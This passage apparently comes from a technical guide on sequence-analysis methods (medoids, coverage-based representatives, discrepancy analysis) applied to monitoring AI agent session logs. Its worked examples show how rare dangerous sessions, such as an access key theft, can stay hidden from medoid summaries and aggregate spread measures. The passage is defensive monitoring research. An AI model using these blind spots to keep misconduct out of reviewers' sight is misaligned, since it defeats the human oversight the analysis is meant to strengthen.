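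K-medoids suited the agent benchmark by Keren and colleagues, who wanted test tasks that reflect common patterns of tool use rather than "isolated outliers". They chose medoids because these are central. A language model then judged whether each medoid was plausible as a real task, and they replaced any implausible one with the closest other member of its group. Both steps favour ordinary tasks.

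### Fixing the coverage instead of the number

With k-medoids the analyst sets the number of representatives and accepts whatever coverage results. Gabadinho and colleagues do the opposite. They set the coverage, meaning the share of sequences that must lie within the neighbourhood radius of some representative, and look for a small set that reaches it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give every distinct sequence a score for how representative it is.
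2. Sort the sequences from most to least representative.
3. Go down the list and keep a sequence only if it lies farther than the radius from every sequence already kept.
4. Recalculate the coverage after each addition and stop when it reaches the target.

Step 3 removes near-duplicates. Without it, the top of the list could be twenty versions of the same routine session. Step 4 can reduce the number of sequences kept. *Summarizing Sets of Categorical Sequences* (Gabadinho, Ritschard and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier version of the procedure, which cut off the list of candidates once they made up 25% of all cases and then kept every non-redundant one. Applied to the three less varied groups of the Northern Irish data, with sequences ranked by frequency, it kept three, three and five histories. With the same ranking and a coverage target of 25%, the later version needs only one, two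 and two.

Everything else depends on the score, and the 2011 procedure offers four.

**Centrality** is the sum of a sequence's distances to all the others. The sequence with the lowest sum, the medoid, ranks first.

**Neighbourhood density** is the number of sequences within the radius, so it ranks candidates by how many sequences each could cover.

**Frequency** is the number of exact copies of a sequence, which is the same as density with a radius of zero. It works for careers, where many people spend 70 months in one job, but is of little use for long agent sessions if hardly any two are identical.

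**Likelihood** comes from a first-order Markov model, in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. The analyst estimates from the data how often each state follows each other state and multiplies the probabilities along the sequence:

P(s) = P(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · p(s₃ | s₂) · … · p(s_ℓ | s_ℓ₋₁)

Because the product is usually tiny, the software sorts by −log P(s), smallest first.

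The largest possible distance between any two of the five six-step coding sessions is 12. A radius of 10% of that distance is 1.2, so sessions at distance 1 count as neighbours. Each density count below includes the session itself. The sessions each occur only once, so they can't be ranked by frequency.

| Session | Sum of distances | Sessions within the radius | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 0.34 |
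| B | 10 | 3 | 0.10 |
| C | 15 | 1 | 0.07 |
| D | 11 | 2 | 0.02 |
| E | 19 | 1 | 0.03 |

Suppose the target is 60% coverage, or three of the five sessions. The three scores then produce three different summaries. Density ranks B first. B covers A, B and D, so the procedure stops with one representative. Centrality ranks A first, which covers only A and B. The next candidate, B, is too close to A, so the procedure drops it and keeps D, which brings coverage to 60% with two representatives. With likelihood, the procedure also starts with A and drops B, but then keeps C.

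Ranking sessions by raw likelihood tends to favour short ones, because each transition multiplies the product by a number of at most one. In the likelihood column, session E ranks above D, even though half of E's steps are questions to the user and it is the farthest from all the other sessions, while D differs from B by a single step. E has only three transitions and D has five. This problem doesn't arise in the Northern Irish data, where every history lasts 70 months, but agent sessions vary a great deal in length. Dividing −log P(s) by the number of transitions would remove most of this effect.

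The current software, documented in TraMineR's *Extracting sets of representative sequences*, uses density and 25% coverage by default. It also offers a fifth score, the mean state frequency, which finds the share of all sequences that are in the same state as the sequence being scored at each position, then averages those shares. Analysts can also supply their own score, so the procedure itself does not require the top-ranked sequences to be typical.

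### How good is the resulting set?

To judge a set of representatives, Gabadinho and colleagues assign every sequence to its nearest representative and then calculate three main figures. Coverage is the share of sequences that lie within the radius of theirs. The mean distance, MD, is the average distance from a sequence to its representative, whether or not it lies within the radius. The third figure, Q, compares the representatives with the centre of the whole group:

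Q = (Σ d(s, c) − Σ d(s, r_s)) / Σ d(s, c)

Here r_s is the representative of sequence s, and c is the centre, an imaginary point whose distance from each sequence is calculated from the distances between the real sequences. A Q of 40% means that sequences are on average 40% closer to their representatives than to the centre, and a negative Q means that they are farther away. A single representative can never score above zero, because no real sequence is closer to the group on average than the centre is, so Q is useful only when there are several representatives.

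A sequence can be assigned to a representative without being covered by it, which requires lying within a set radius. In the largest Northern Irish group, the one representative selected by density is a young person who had a short spell of training and then worked for the rest of the period. All 265 members of the group are assigned to this history, but only 99 lie within the radius of 14. The mean distance from all 265 to the representative is 27.6, compared with 18.3 to the centre, which gives a Q of −51%. A chart that labels this history "265 people" gives the correct number assigned, but 166 of those people had histories that lie outside the radius.

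### The test on 712 histories

Gabadinho and colleagues selected representatives within each of the four groups of Northern Irish histories, which have 265, 153, 194 and 100 members. The fourth group is the most varied, with 89 distinct histories out of 100. The table gives the number of representatives needed in each group under each score.

| Score | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
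|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 1, 1, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 5, 10 | 12, 8, 28, 33 |
| Frequency | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 6, 18 | 20, 9, 34, 37 |
| Likelihood | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 6, 11 | 14, 9, 31, 34 |
| Centrality | 2, 2, 2, 14 | 4, 10, 13, 26 | 17, 15, 48, 45 |

Density never needs more representatives than another score, as expected, because it ranks candidates by the number of sequences they could cover. At the 25% target, it picks six histories. Three are quick entry into work, school followed by higher education and then a job, and further education followed by a job. The other three come from the most varied group and show long training that leads to employment and two routes into lasting joblessness. These six histories cover only 231 of the 712 young people, so about two thirds of the sample have no close representative.

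The number of representatives needed rises quickly with the coverage target. Over all four groups, selecting by density takes 6 histories for 25% coverage, 20 for 50% and 81 for 75%. In the most varied group, going from 10 representatives to 33 covers only 24 more people, so almost every new representative stands only for its own history. Full coverage takes about a quarter of all the histories in groups 1 and 2 and 60% in group 4. Once the dense regions are covered, the remaining histories are too scattered for a few representatives to summarise.

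The score that needs the fewest representatives can give a worse fit than one that needs more. In group 2, at the 25% target, density picks one history, which gives a coverage of 31% and a mean distance of 39.1 from person to representative. Frequency picks two, which raise coverage to 41% and cut the mean distance by more than half, to 18.7. Frequency gives the best Q in three of the four groups, because every exact copy of a representative has a distance of zero. An operator who reports coverage alone would miss this, because coverage doesn't measure how far away the uncovered sessions are.

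### Why centrality covers so little

In the table, centrality needs 14 histories to reach 25% coverage of group 4, while density needs three. To see how this happens, suppose a log contains 50 bug fixes, 50 document searches, and one odd session that is part bug fix and part search. Sessions of the same type are 10 apart, sessions of different types are 40 apart, and the odd session is 20 from each of the others.

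The odd session is 20 away from each of the other 100 sessions, so its distances total 2,000. A bug fix is 10 away from each of the 49 other bug fixes, 40 from each of the 50 searches and 20 from the odd session, for a total of 2,510. Each search has the same total. The odd session is therefore the medoid, because its total is the smallest, but with a radius of 14 it covers only itself, while any bug fix would have covered 50 sessions.

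Group 4 in the Northern Irish data resembles this log. It mixes people who found work after training with people who had long spells of joblessness, and a history that lies between the two outcomes can be central without being common. Judging by the table, choosing the most central histories first can work badly. Coverage was still below 25% after 13 representatives, and the fourteenth raised it to 35%. The fourteenth therefore covered at least 11 new people out of 100, but it was chosen after 13 histories that were closer to the middle and together covered at most 24.

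The procedure makes this worse by ranking all the sequences only once, at the start, by their distance to the whole group. After keeping the medoid, it considers the second most central sequence, then the third. It keeps any that lie even just outside the radius of those already kept, so the set spreads slowly outward from the centre. Sequences far from the centre come last, however many near neighbours they have. The building phase of PAM also starts with the medoid, but it then adds whichever sequence most reduces the remaining distances. In the example log, that would be a bug fix or a search. Centrality is therefore a weak way to rank candidates for a set, even though medoids work well as the centres of groups that are already fairly uniform.

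### Relative frequency groups

Fasang and Liao (2014), in *Visualizing Sequences in the Social Sciences*, use medoids differently. They observe that existing graphs either show individual sequences, which becomes unreadable with thousands of them, or summarise them. They propose relative frequency sequence plots as a middle ground. Their example is family formation among women in Germany.

The analyst sorts all the sequences, cuts the sorted list into k groups of equal size, finds the medoid of each group, and draws the medoids as horizontal bars, one above the other. Each bar stands for the same number of sequences, so the plot shows proportions directly. If 20 of 100 bars show an agent that asks the user a question before editing anything, the agent does this in roughly a fifth of the logged sequences. A k-medoids summary shows proportions only if the analyst also reports the size of each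 group.

TraMineR's *Relative Frequency Groups* sets k, the number of groups, by default to 100 or a tenth of the number of cases, whichever is smaller. The example log of 10,000 sessions would give 100 groups of 100, and the Northern Irish data about 71 groups of ten. According to TraMineRextras' *Relative Frequency Sequence Plots*, co-written by Fasang and Liao, larger and more varied collections need more groups, but more than about 200 bars would generally be too many to draw.

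The sort determines which sequences are grouped together. An analyst can sort by something meaningful, such as the age at which a person leaves the parental home or, for an agent, the step at which it first changes a file. The default is multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into coordinates. The software sorts by the first coordinate, the single line that best reproduces the distances. One line can't preserve all the distances, so two quite different sequences may land close together. The cuts also fall at fixed intervals, regardless of where one type of sequence ends and another begins. Some groups will therefore mix unlike sequences, and the medoid of such a group may be as misleading as the odd session between the bug fixes and the searches.

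The software measures overall fit by comparing the mean distance to the group medoids with the mean distance to the medoid of the entire collection. This measure is much like Q, but its benchmark is a real sequence instead of an imaginary centre. The software also reports an F statistic and a p-value, but according to its documentation, the p-value should be treated with caution because the F statistic is not a true F value.

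An overall figure can't show which groups fit badly, so the plot has a second panel with a box plot for each group of the distances from its members to its medoid. Each box spans the middle half of the distances. Suppose two groups of ten sessions both have a routine bug fix as their medoid. In one group, the other nine sessions are between 6 and 12 away from it. In the other, five are within 12 and four are more than 60 away. The two groups' bars look alike, but the second group's box is far longer because "routine bug fix" describes four of its ten sessions poorly. A single point high above a short box would mark one session that the medoid doesn't resemble, and an analyst could then open that session's log.

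The panel also gives information about the sequences themselves, as Fasang, Liao and their co-authors note in the documentation. Short boxes at one end of the sorted list and long ones at the other mean that one kind of path is nearly uniform and another varies widely. The boxes are informative only with at least five to ten sequences per group, so an analyst who splits the log into more groups to get more precise medoids will eventually have too few sequences in each for the panel to show how far to trust those medoids.

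## What do discrepancy measures show about a group of sessions?

The box plots beside a relative frequency plot show the spread within each small group of sessions in a log. Sequence analysts also measure the spread of a whole collection with a single number, the discrepancy. It extends variance to objects that have no mean, so an operator can calculate it for a log using only the distances between sessions.

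### From variance to discrepancy

Textbooks usually define the variance of n numbers through their mean ȳ, as the average squared deviation from it. Sessions have no mean, but the variance can do without one. Write each difference as yᵢ − yⱼ = (yᵢ − ȳ) − (yⱼ − ȳ), square it, and add over all pairs:

Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)² = n Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)² + n Σⱼ (yⱼ − ȳ)² − 2 Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ) · Σⱼ (yⱼ − ȳ)

Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the last term vanishes, and the first two are the same sum. Dividing by 2n² gives

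(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)² = (1/2n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)²

For example, three sessions of 2, 4 and 9 steps have a mean length of 5. The squared deviations are 9, 1 and 16, so the variance is 26/3, or about 8.7. The squared differences between pairs are 4, 25 and 49, which add up to 156 when each pair is counted in both directions. Dividing 156 by 18 (2 × 3²) also gives about 8.7.

The right-hand side contains only differences between pairs. Studer, Ritschard and colleagues (2010), in *Discrepancy Analysis of Complex Objects Using Dissimilarities*, therefore put a distance in place of each squared difference:

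s² = (1/2n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ d(i, j)

The discrepancy of a group is half the mean distance over all ordered pairs of sequences, including each sequence paired with itself at distance zero. The distances between the five short coding sessions A to E add up to 64 when each pair counts twice, so their discrepancy is half of 64/25, or 1.28.

An earlier method for comparing ecosystems used the squared distance d² instead. Studer and colleagues prefer the plain distance, partly because it ensures that no sequence contributes negatively to the total if the triangle inequality holds. This choice is a drawback for anyone looking for rare sessions, because squaring would give large distances more weight.

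### The distance to the centre

The same algebra gives the distance from a sequence x to the centre c of its group, the imaginary point used in calculating Q:

d(x, c) = (1/n) Σᵢ d(x, i) − s²

The distance from x to the centre is the mean distance from x to every sequence in the group, minus the discrepancy s². Session A has a mean distance of 9/5 = 1.8, so it lies 1.8 − 1.28 = 0.52 from the centre. The others lie at 0.72 (B), 0.92 (D), 1.72 (C) and 2.52 (E). Because the same s² is subtracted from every mean, the real session closest to the centre is always the medoid.

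The five distances average 1.28, the same as the discrepancy. The two are equal in any group, which is why Studer and Ritschard, in *Compute distances to the center of a group*, describe a sequence's distance to the centre as its contribution to the discrepancy.

A distance to the centre can be negative if the measure violates the triangle inequality. Studer and colleagues give the example of three people, one of whom often meets the other two, who never meet each other. If the distance is 1 between people who meet often and 10 between people who never meet, the first person's distance to the centre is −0.67. Optimal matching with the costs used here satisfies the inequality, so its distances to the centre cannot be negative.

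### How much of the spread does a grouping explain?

An operator usually wants to know what the spread is associated with, such as the model version, the product or the customer. In *Discrepancy Analysis of State Sequences* (2011), Studer, Ritschard, Gabadinho and Müller adapt the analysis of variance to this question. The total sum of squares, SST, is n·s² for the whole collection. The within-group sum, SSW, adds up the same quantity for each group separately, and the remainder, SSB, comes from differences between the groups' centres. The pseudo-R² is the share of the discrepancy that the grouping explains:

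R² = SSB / SST

A second statistic, the pseudo-F, compares explained with unexplained discrepancy for n sequences in m groups:

F = [SSB / (m − 1)] / [SSW / (n − m)]

The standard tables for F assume normally distributed data, and sequences don't meet that assumption, so the analyst runs a permutation test. The software shuffles the group labels among the sequences, recalculates F, and repeats this many times. If hardly any shuffle produces an F as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between groups. Studer and colleagues recommend 1,000 shuffles for a test at the 5% level and 5,000 at the 1% level.

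Their 2010 example follows the working lives of 1,560 people in Switzerland between the ages of 25 and 40. Sex explained 23.5% of the discrepancy, and none of 1,000 shuffles reached its F of 478. No other factor explained more than 2.6%. The number of children explained 8.5% of the discrepancy among women but only 0.4% among men, a share that chance could easily produce. For the Northern Irish school leavers, exam results at the end of compulsory school explained 8.3% of the discrepancy, according to TraMineR's *Run discrepancy analyses to study how sequences are related to covariates*.

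The method needs no clustering beforehand. *Beyond the search of ideal typical sequences* (Studer and Bürgin, 2012) shows that clustering can hide differences between groups. Studer and Bürgin sorted the same 712 histories into three clusters, then constructed an artificial factor that divided people within each cluster. The usual test found no evidence that the factor was related to the clusters (p = 0.999), yet the factor explained 9.2% of the discrepancy. By comparison, having an unemployed father explained 1.3%. Similarly, two versions of a model could have the same shares of bug fixes, searches and bookings but handle each differently, and comparing cluster sizes would not reveal the change.

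A low p-value can accompany a small effect. *Chapter 6.2.2 Bayesian Information Criterion and the Likelihood Ratio Test* analyses a German dataset of 1,027 working lives, in which living in the East or the West explained only about 1% of the discrepancy (p = 0.001). Session logs are far larger, so almost any difference between two versions will be statistically significant, and R², the share of discrepancy explained, is more informative than the p-value.

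### Unequal spread and regression trees

Groups can also differ in how varied they are. Among the Swiss careers, the discrepancy was 0.118 for men and 0.614 for women, because most men worked full time throughout while women followed many different paths. Generalised versions of Bartlett's and Levene's tests check whether such a gap could be due to chance. Levene's version compares how far the members of each group are from its centre, again with shuffled labels. In the German data, *Exploring group-specific discrepancies* finds a discrepancy of 12.1 for women and 7.3 for men, and the difference is significant by the Levene test.

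Two groups can have the same spread and still behave differently. West German women had a discrepancy of 11.88 and East German women 11.95, but region still explained about 2% of the differences among women's careers (p = 0.001). The two groups were about equally varied around slightly different centres. An agent's habits could shift in the same way from one week to the next without visibly changing the weekly discrepancy.

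When an operator has recorded many attributes, they can search them with a regression tree. The procedure tries every two-way split on a single attribute, keeps the one with the highest pseudo-R² if it passes a permutation test, and repeats the search within each part. *Measuring Associations Between Sequences and Covariates I* gives such a tree for the German careers. The first split, by sex, explains 9.7% of the total discrepancy. Having a high-school degree then explains 14.9% of the remaining discrepancy among men and 4.3% among women. The four final groups account for 16.9% of the total.

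A tree for an agent log might split first by product and then by whether the agent had permission to run shell commands. But under the defaults that Studer and Ritschard list in *Dissimilarity Tree*, every group must hold at least 5% of the cases. In a log of 10,000 sessions that is 500, so ten dangerous sessions could not form their own group. The defaults also allow at most four successive splits, or 16 final groups, fewer than the 45 types of task in the example log. An operator can relax both limits, but a tree can split only on recorded attributes, so it isolates dangerous sessions only if one of those attributes happens to coincide with them.

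### Ten dangerous sessions among 10,000

Before the ten dangerous sessions are added to the example log, each ordinary session has 221 others of its own type at distance 10 and 9,768 of other types at distance 40. The mean distance is 39.33, so the discrepancy is 19.67.

Putting the ten sessions back raises the mean distance of an ordinary session slightly, to 39.41. Each of the ten is 120 from every ordinary session and has a mean distance of 119.89. The average over the whole log is then 39.49, so the discrepancy rises 0.4%, to 19.75.

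Making the ten sessions stranger would hardly help. If they lay 140 from every ordinary session, the largest distance possible, the increase would be 0.5%. In general, when a small share p of sessions lies at distance D from all the rest, the discrepancy rises by about

p · (D − 2s²)

If p is one in a thousand, even the most extreme behaviour can add only about a thousandth of D. Squaring the distances would make the measure more sensitive, but the increase would still be only 1.6%.

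If the ten sessions were already labelled, the operator could use the label as a grouping. SST is 197,467 and SSW is 196,510, so the grouping would have a pseudo-R² of only 0.48%, even though it separates the ten sessions perfectly. Grouping the ordinary sessions by type of task explains about 75% of their discrepancy. An operator who looked only for groupings with a high pseudo-R² would therefore discard the most important one. The permutation test would be more helpful, because F is about 49 and random labels would essentially never pick out the same ten sessions. But the operator could run this test only with the label, and so only after the sessions had been found.

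The individual distances to the centre are far more revealing:

| | Mean distance to all sessions | Discrepancy | Distance to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary session | 39.41 | 19.75 | 19.67 |
| Dangerous session | 119.89 | 19.75 | 100.14 |

A chart of all 10,000 distances would have 9,990 points at about 20 and ten at about 100. The discrepancy is the average of these distances, which is still about 20, so the ten barely affect it. Other aggregate measures have the same problem. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes medical imaging models whose high overall accuracy can mask a consistent failure to detect a rare but aggressive cancer.

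Sociologists already use individual distances to choose cases for close reading. The TraMineRextras documentation *Sequence marginality and gain indicators* defines a sequence's "marginality" as its distance from the centre of its own group, so a high value marks an untypical case. Ranking sessions by marginality is one selection rule that can pick out rare sessions.

The contrast in the table depends on the favourable distance of 120. The access key theft is at most 12 from other bug fixes, and if it is still 40 from other types of task, it lies about 19.7 from the centre, the same as an ordinary session. But a harmless 300-step bug fix would be at least 230 from every 70-step session and therefore at least 210 from the centre, twice as far as the dangerous sessions.

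### Smaller groups make the measure more sensitive

The share p is larger in a smaller group, so the operator can calculate a separate discrepancy for each type of task. In the example log, a type with 222 ordinary sessions has a discrepancy of 4.98. Adding dangerous sessions to it has a much larger effect than adding them to the whole log:

| Group | Dangerous sessions added | Discrepancy before | Discrepancy after | Increase |
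|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 10 | 19.67 | 19.75 | 0.4% |
| One type of task | 1 | 4.98 | 5.47 | 10% |
| One type of task | 10 | 4.98 | 9.52 | 91% |

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) makes a similar proposal for agents in use. It argues that averages mostly reflect frequent, easy cases and obscure rare, severe failures, so it monitors the variance within each category as well as the mean. The calculation supports this up to a point. A jump of 91% would be hard to miss, but the operator first has to assign each dangerous session to a type, perhaps from the user's request or the product in use. If the ten sessions end up in ten different types, each type rises by only 10%, and an operator who watches 45 types every week should expect some of them to move that much for harmless reasons.

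### Comparing versions and weeks

Discrepancy is better suited to questions about ordinary behaviour. Suppose a new model version handles repeated tasks less predictably, so that the distance between two sessions of the same type rises from 10 to 14. The discrepancy within each type rises by 40%, but the discrepancy of the whole log rises by only 0.2%, because most pairs of sessions involve different tasks. A fair comparison of two versions therefore uses the same tasks for both and measures the discrepancy within each task.

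Researchers who study agent reliability already use measures closely related to discrepancy. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) averages the similarity of all pairs of an agent's trajectories, once across all tasks and once within each task. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) calculates consistency as 1 minus the mean edit distance between runs, with each distance divided by the length of the longer run. If that mean covers all pairs in a large set of runs, a consistency of 0.8 corresponds to a discrepancy of about 0.1 on the same scale.

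Measured discrepancy depends on the distance used to compare sessions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that agents choose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but vary in the order, so a distance that ignores order would make them look more consistent than they are. Discrepancy also depends on how the actions are labelled. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the sequence of tools an agent calls from the arguments it passes to them, and hypothesizes that the tools are much more stable. If so, an agent could have a low discrepancy in its tool calls while the files it opens vary widely.

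Any comparison also needs a baseline, since two samples from an unchanged agent will differ a little. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* measured this for the mix of actions, using separate samples of 25 trajectories. Samples from the same agent differed by a median of 0.060 to 0.069, well below the 0.149 to 0.244 between different agents. Such checks are not routine. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies of how deployed models change over time and finds that none states the smallest change it could detect. Without that figure, a report of "no change" may mean only that the change was too small to detect.

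Resolution is the main difficulty with rare sessions, because they change the discrepancy very little. If the example log covered one week, and the week before had the same ordinary sessions but no dangerous ones, a test of whether the week explains any discrepancy would find nothing. Its F would be 0.28, below the average of about 1 for shuffled labels. The test for unequal spread would detect the difference, since shuffling would put all ten dangerous sessions in the same week only about once in 500 tries. But it succeeds because every ordinary session in the example is exactly the same distance from the centre. In a real log these distances vary, and if their standard deviation were 10, chance alone would typically move the weekly discrepancy by about 10/√10,000 = 0.1, more than the 0.08 that the dangerous sessions add.

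A larger log reduces this noise. With a million sessions a week, the noise would fall to 0.01, and a rise of 0.08 would stand out. But changes in what users ask for also move the discrepancy, and more data doesn't remove that effect. Suppose one type of task grows from 222 sessions a week to 950, while the other types shrink to keep the total the same. The log becomes more uniform, and the discrepancy falls from 19.67 to 19.58. If the ten dangerous sessions appear that same week, they raise it back to 19.67, so it looks unchanged from the week before.

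## Does a medoid summary show rare dangerous sessions?

A discrepancy reduces a whole log to one number, so ten sessions among 10,000 can easily go unnoticed. A medoid is an actual session that someone can read, and its definition allows it to be a dangerous one. In the example log, however, an operator needs at least 46 medoids to get one from the dangerous group.

### One medoid

If more than about half of a log consists of similar sessions, a session far from all of them cannot be the medoid. This follows from the triangle inequality.

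Suppose a log has n sessions, and a share q of them form a group in which any two are within δ of each other. Let y be a session at least D from every member of the group. Let g be the member closest to y, and let a be the distance between them, so a ≥ D. To check whether y could be the medoid, we compare its total distance to all sessions with g's.

Each of the qn members of the group is at most δ from g and at least a from y, because no member is closer to y than g. Each member therefore adds at least a − δ more to y's total than to g's.

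For any other session v, the triangle inequality gives d(g, v) ≤ a + d(y, v). Each of these (1 − q)n sessions can therefore add at most a more to g's total than to y's. Together,

total(y) − total(g) ≥ qn(a − δ) − (1 − q)n·a = n[(2q − 1)a − qδ]

If the right-hand side is positive, g has the smaller total and y is not the medoid. When q is more than half, a larger a only increases the right-hand side, so it is enough to check the smallest possible value, a = D. The condition is then (2q − 1)D > qδ, or

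q > D / (2D − δ)

*Loss minimization and parameter estimation with heavy tails* (2013) proves an equivalent result for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality and shows that the bound cannot be improved in general. With δ = 10, the group must make up 67% of the log to rule out a session at distance 20, 57% at distance 40 and 52% at distance 120. The threshold approaches one half as D grows.

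The odd session shows how exact the two-thirds threshold is. It was part bug fix and part search, at distance 20 from every other session, and it became the medoid of a log with 50 bug fixes and 50 searches, where neither type had a majority. With 67 bug fixes and 33 searches, it ties with a bug fix, each having a total distance of 2,000. Replacing one of those searches with a bug fix raises the bug fixes' share to 67.3% of the 101 sessions, just over the threshold, and a bug fix becomes the medoid.

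In the example log, all the ordinary sessions are within 40 of each other and the dangerous ones are 120 away, so the threshold is 120/200, or 60%. Ordinary sessions make up 99.9% of the log, and the dangerous ones would have to grow from 0.1% to about 42% before one became the medoid.

### Why analysts want this resistance

For most purposes this is an advantage. A single extreme value can move a mean arbitrarily far. For example, 99 sessions of 70 steps and one of 7,000 have a mean length of 139, which describes none of them. The geometric median is similar to the medoid but need not be a real data point. *Distributed Robust Learning* (2014) gives its breakdown point as 0.5, which means that outliers must make up at least half of the data before they can move it arbitrarily far.

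With fewer strange points, the effect can be tiny. A lemma in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (2013) implies that if 90% of the points lie within a distance r of some location, the geometric median lies within 1.01r of it, wherever the other 10% are. The guarantee for medoids in *Loss minimization and parameter estimation with heavy tails* is looser, at 3.25r for the same 90%, partly because a medoid must be one of the observed points, but it also doesn't depend on how far away the strange points are.

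This makes a medoid a good summary of ordinary behaviour. If a few logs are corrupt or a few agents get stuck in a loop, the operator still sees a typical bug fix. But a medoid also hides a few dangerous sessions, because the calculation doesn't distinguish a theft from a corrupt log.

### Forty-five medoids for ordinary work

With several medoids, a minority can get one of its own. Whether it does depends on how much its medoid would reduce the total distance from all sessions to their nearest medoid. Once the summary contains at least one ordinary session, the possible additions to the example log save the following amounts:

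| Next medoid | Distance before | Distance after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an ordinary type that has none | 222 × 40 = 8,880 | 221 × 10 = 2,210 | 6,670 |
| From the dangerous group | 10 × 120 = 1,200 | 9 × 10 = 90 | 1,110 |
| A second one from an ordinary type | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Adding a medoid for an ordinary type reduces the total distance six times as much as adding one for the dangerous group, so all 45 ordinary types get a medoid first and the dangerous group gets the 46th. Swapping medoids afterwards doesn't bring a dangerous session into a summary of 45, because the total distance is 100,650 with 45 ordinary medoids and would rise to 106,210 if a dangerous session replaced one of them.

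The dangerous sessions are three times as far from the nearest medoid as an unrepresented ordinary type is, which partly makes up for their small number. If there were 61 of them, or 0.6% of the log, giving them a medoid would reduce the total distance by 6,720, and they would get one before most of the ordinary types. Medoids can therefore show a minority that is small but not very rare, if it is this different from the other sessions.

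Collecting more data doesn't change the order. In a log of 100,000 sessions with 100 dangerous ones, the savings are ten times as large for both kinds of group, so the dangerous group still comes 46th. More variety in the ordinary work pushes it further down. In the original log, any ordinary type with at least 37 sessions saves more than the ten dangerous sessions do. If the ordinary sessions fell into 200 types of about 50 each, the dangerous group would get the 201st medoid, and an operator who could read only fifty would not see it.

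In *Clustering Oligarchies*, Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues (2013) study this resistance in general, examining how much a small added set of points, an "oligarchy", can change the way an algorithm groups the rest. When the original data form clear, balanced clusters and distances have an upper limit, k-medoids groups them in nearly the same way with or without the added set. Their bound is informative only for clusters much more clearly separated than the types in the example log, where the gap between types is four times the spread within a type. The direct calculation is therefore more useful here.

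They recommend such methods for data that may contain errors, such as self-reports in psychological studies, and for dividing customers into large marketing groups. Their counterexample is placing fire stations in a district where every household must be within quick reach of one, so a few remote houses should affect where the stations go. An operator looking for rare dangerous sessions has a problem more like placing fire stations than grouping customers.

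### One very long session

This result requires the upper limit on distances. Ackerman and colleagues note that without one, even a single outlier can completely change the grouping. *Near-optimal Coresets for Robust Clustering* (2022) describes the same weakness in k-median clustering, where an adversary can add a few distant points to pull the centres towards them.

Optimal matching sets no such limit if sessions can be any length. In the example log, a single session of more than 6,740 steps would be at a distance of more than 6,670 from every other session, so it would become a medoid and leave one fewer for the ordinary types. An agent that runs for days could reach that length without doing anything wrong. Dividing each distance by the length of the longer of the two sessions restores the limit.

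Some newer methods leave out distant points. *Near-optimal Coresets for Robust Clustering* studies a version of the problem in which the algorithm chooses k centres and may ignore the m points farthest from them, which the paper describes as most likely to be noise. *Simple KNN-Based Outlier Detection Achieves Robust Clustering* (2026) traces this family of methods to Charikar and colleagues, whose algorithm could remove more points than permitted in return for a guarantee on the quality of the rest. If an operator allowed ten removals in the example log and asked for 45 medoids, the best solution would discard exactly the ten dangerous sessions, which would be more useful to a safety review than the medoids.

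### Coverage of 99.9%

The density score in Gabadinho and colleagues' coverage procedure is the number of sessions within the radius of a given session, including itself. The score is 222 for an ordinary session and ten for a dangerous one, so all the ordinary sessions come first in the list of candidates. Each new representative covers one type, or 2.22% of the log.

| Coverage target | Representatives needed | Coverage reached |
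|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12 | 26.6% |
| 50% | 23 | 51.1% |
| 75% | 34 | 75.5% |
| 95% | 43 | 95.5% |
| 99% | 45 | 99.9% |
| Above 99.9% | 46 | 100% |

At TraMineR's default target of 25%, the procedure stops after 12 representatives, leaving out 33 ordinary types and the dangerous group. Ordinary sessions alone are enough to meet even a 99% target. The operator has to set the target above 99.9% to force the procedure to include a group that makes up one in a thousand sessions.

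Ranking by centrality gives the same result, because the dangerous sessions have the largest total distances and come last.

Such a target takes only 46 representatives here because the example has 45 clear-cut types. For the 712 Northern Irish histories, even 75% coverage took 81 representatives. In a real log, the last percent would include many kinds of harmless one-off sessions, and each might need its own representative.

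### Reading at random

How do these summaries compare with no method at all? If a share p of sessions is dangerous and the operator reads m sessions chosen at random, the probability that at least one of them is dangerous is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If one session in a thousand is dangerous, a random sample of 100 has a 9.5% chance of including at least one. The operator would have to read about 3,000 random sessions to raise that chance to 95%.

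| Share of dangerous sessions | Chance of at least one in 100 | Sessions to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | about 300,000 |

The formula assumes a log much larger than the sample. In the example log of 10,000 sessions, about 2,600 are enough for a 95% chance, because each ordinary session the operator reads leaves fewer ordinary ones unread.

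An operator who reads 45 sessions has a 4.4% chance of finding a dangerous one if the sessions are picked at random, and no chance if they are the best 45 medoids. With 46 sessions, the chance is 4.5% at random and 100% with medoids. The operator doesn't know in advance whether the budget is large enough for the medoids to include a dangerous session.

Random reading is a poor way to learn what the system ordinarily does. Forty-five random sessions would include only about 29 of the 45 types of task, while 45 medoids would include them all. But the chance of finding a dangerous session at random depends only on how common such sessions are, not on the choice of labels and distances or the number of ordinary types. The reader would still have to recognise that the session was dangerous.

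### When medoids do reach the dangerous group

According to the calculations, medoids can reveal dangerous sessions in three situations. The first is when the dangerous group is large enough, as with the 61 sessions above. An exploit that spreads from one copy of an agent to many others could produce that many sessions, but a single user's attempt to obtain explosives could not.

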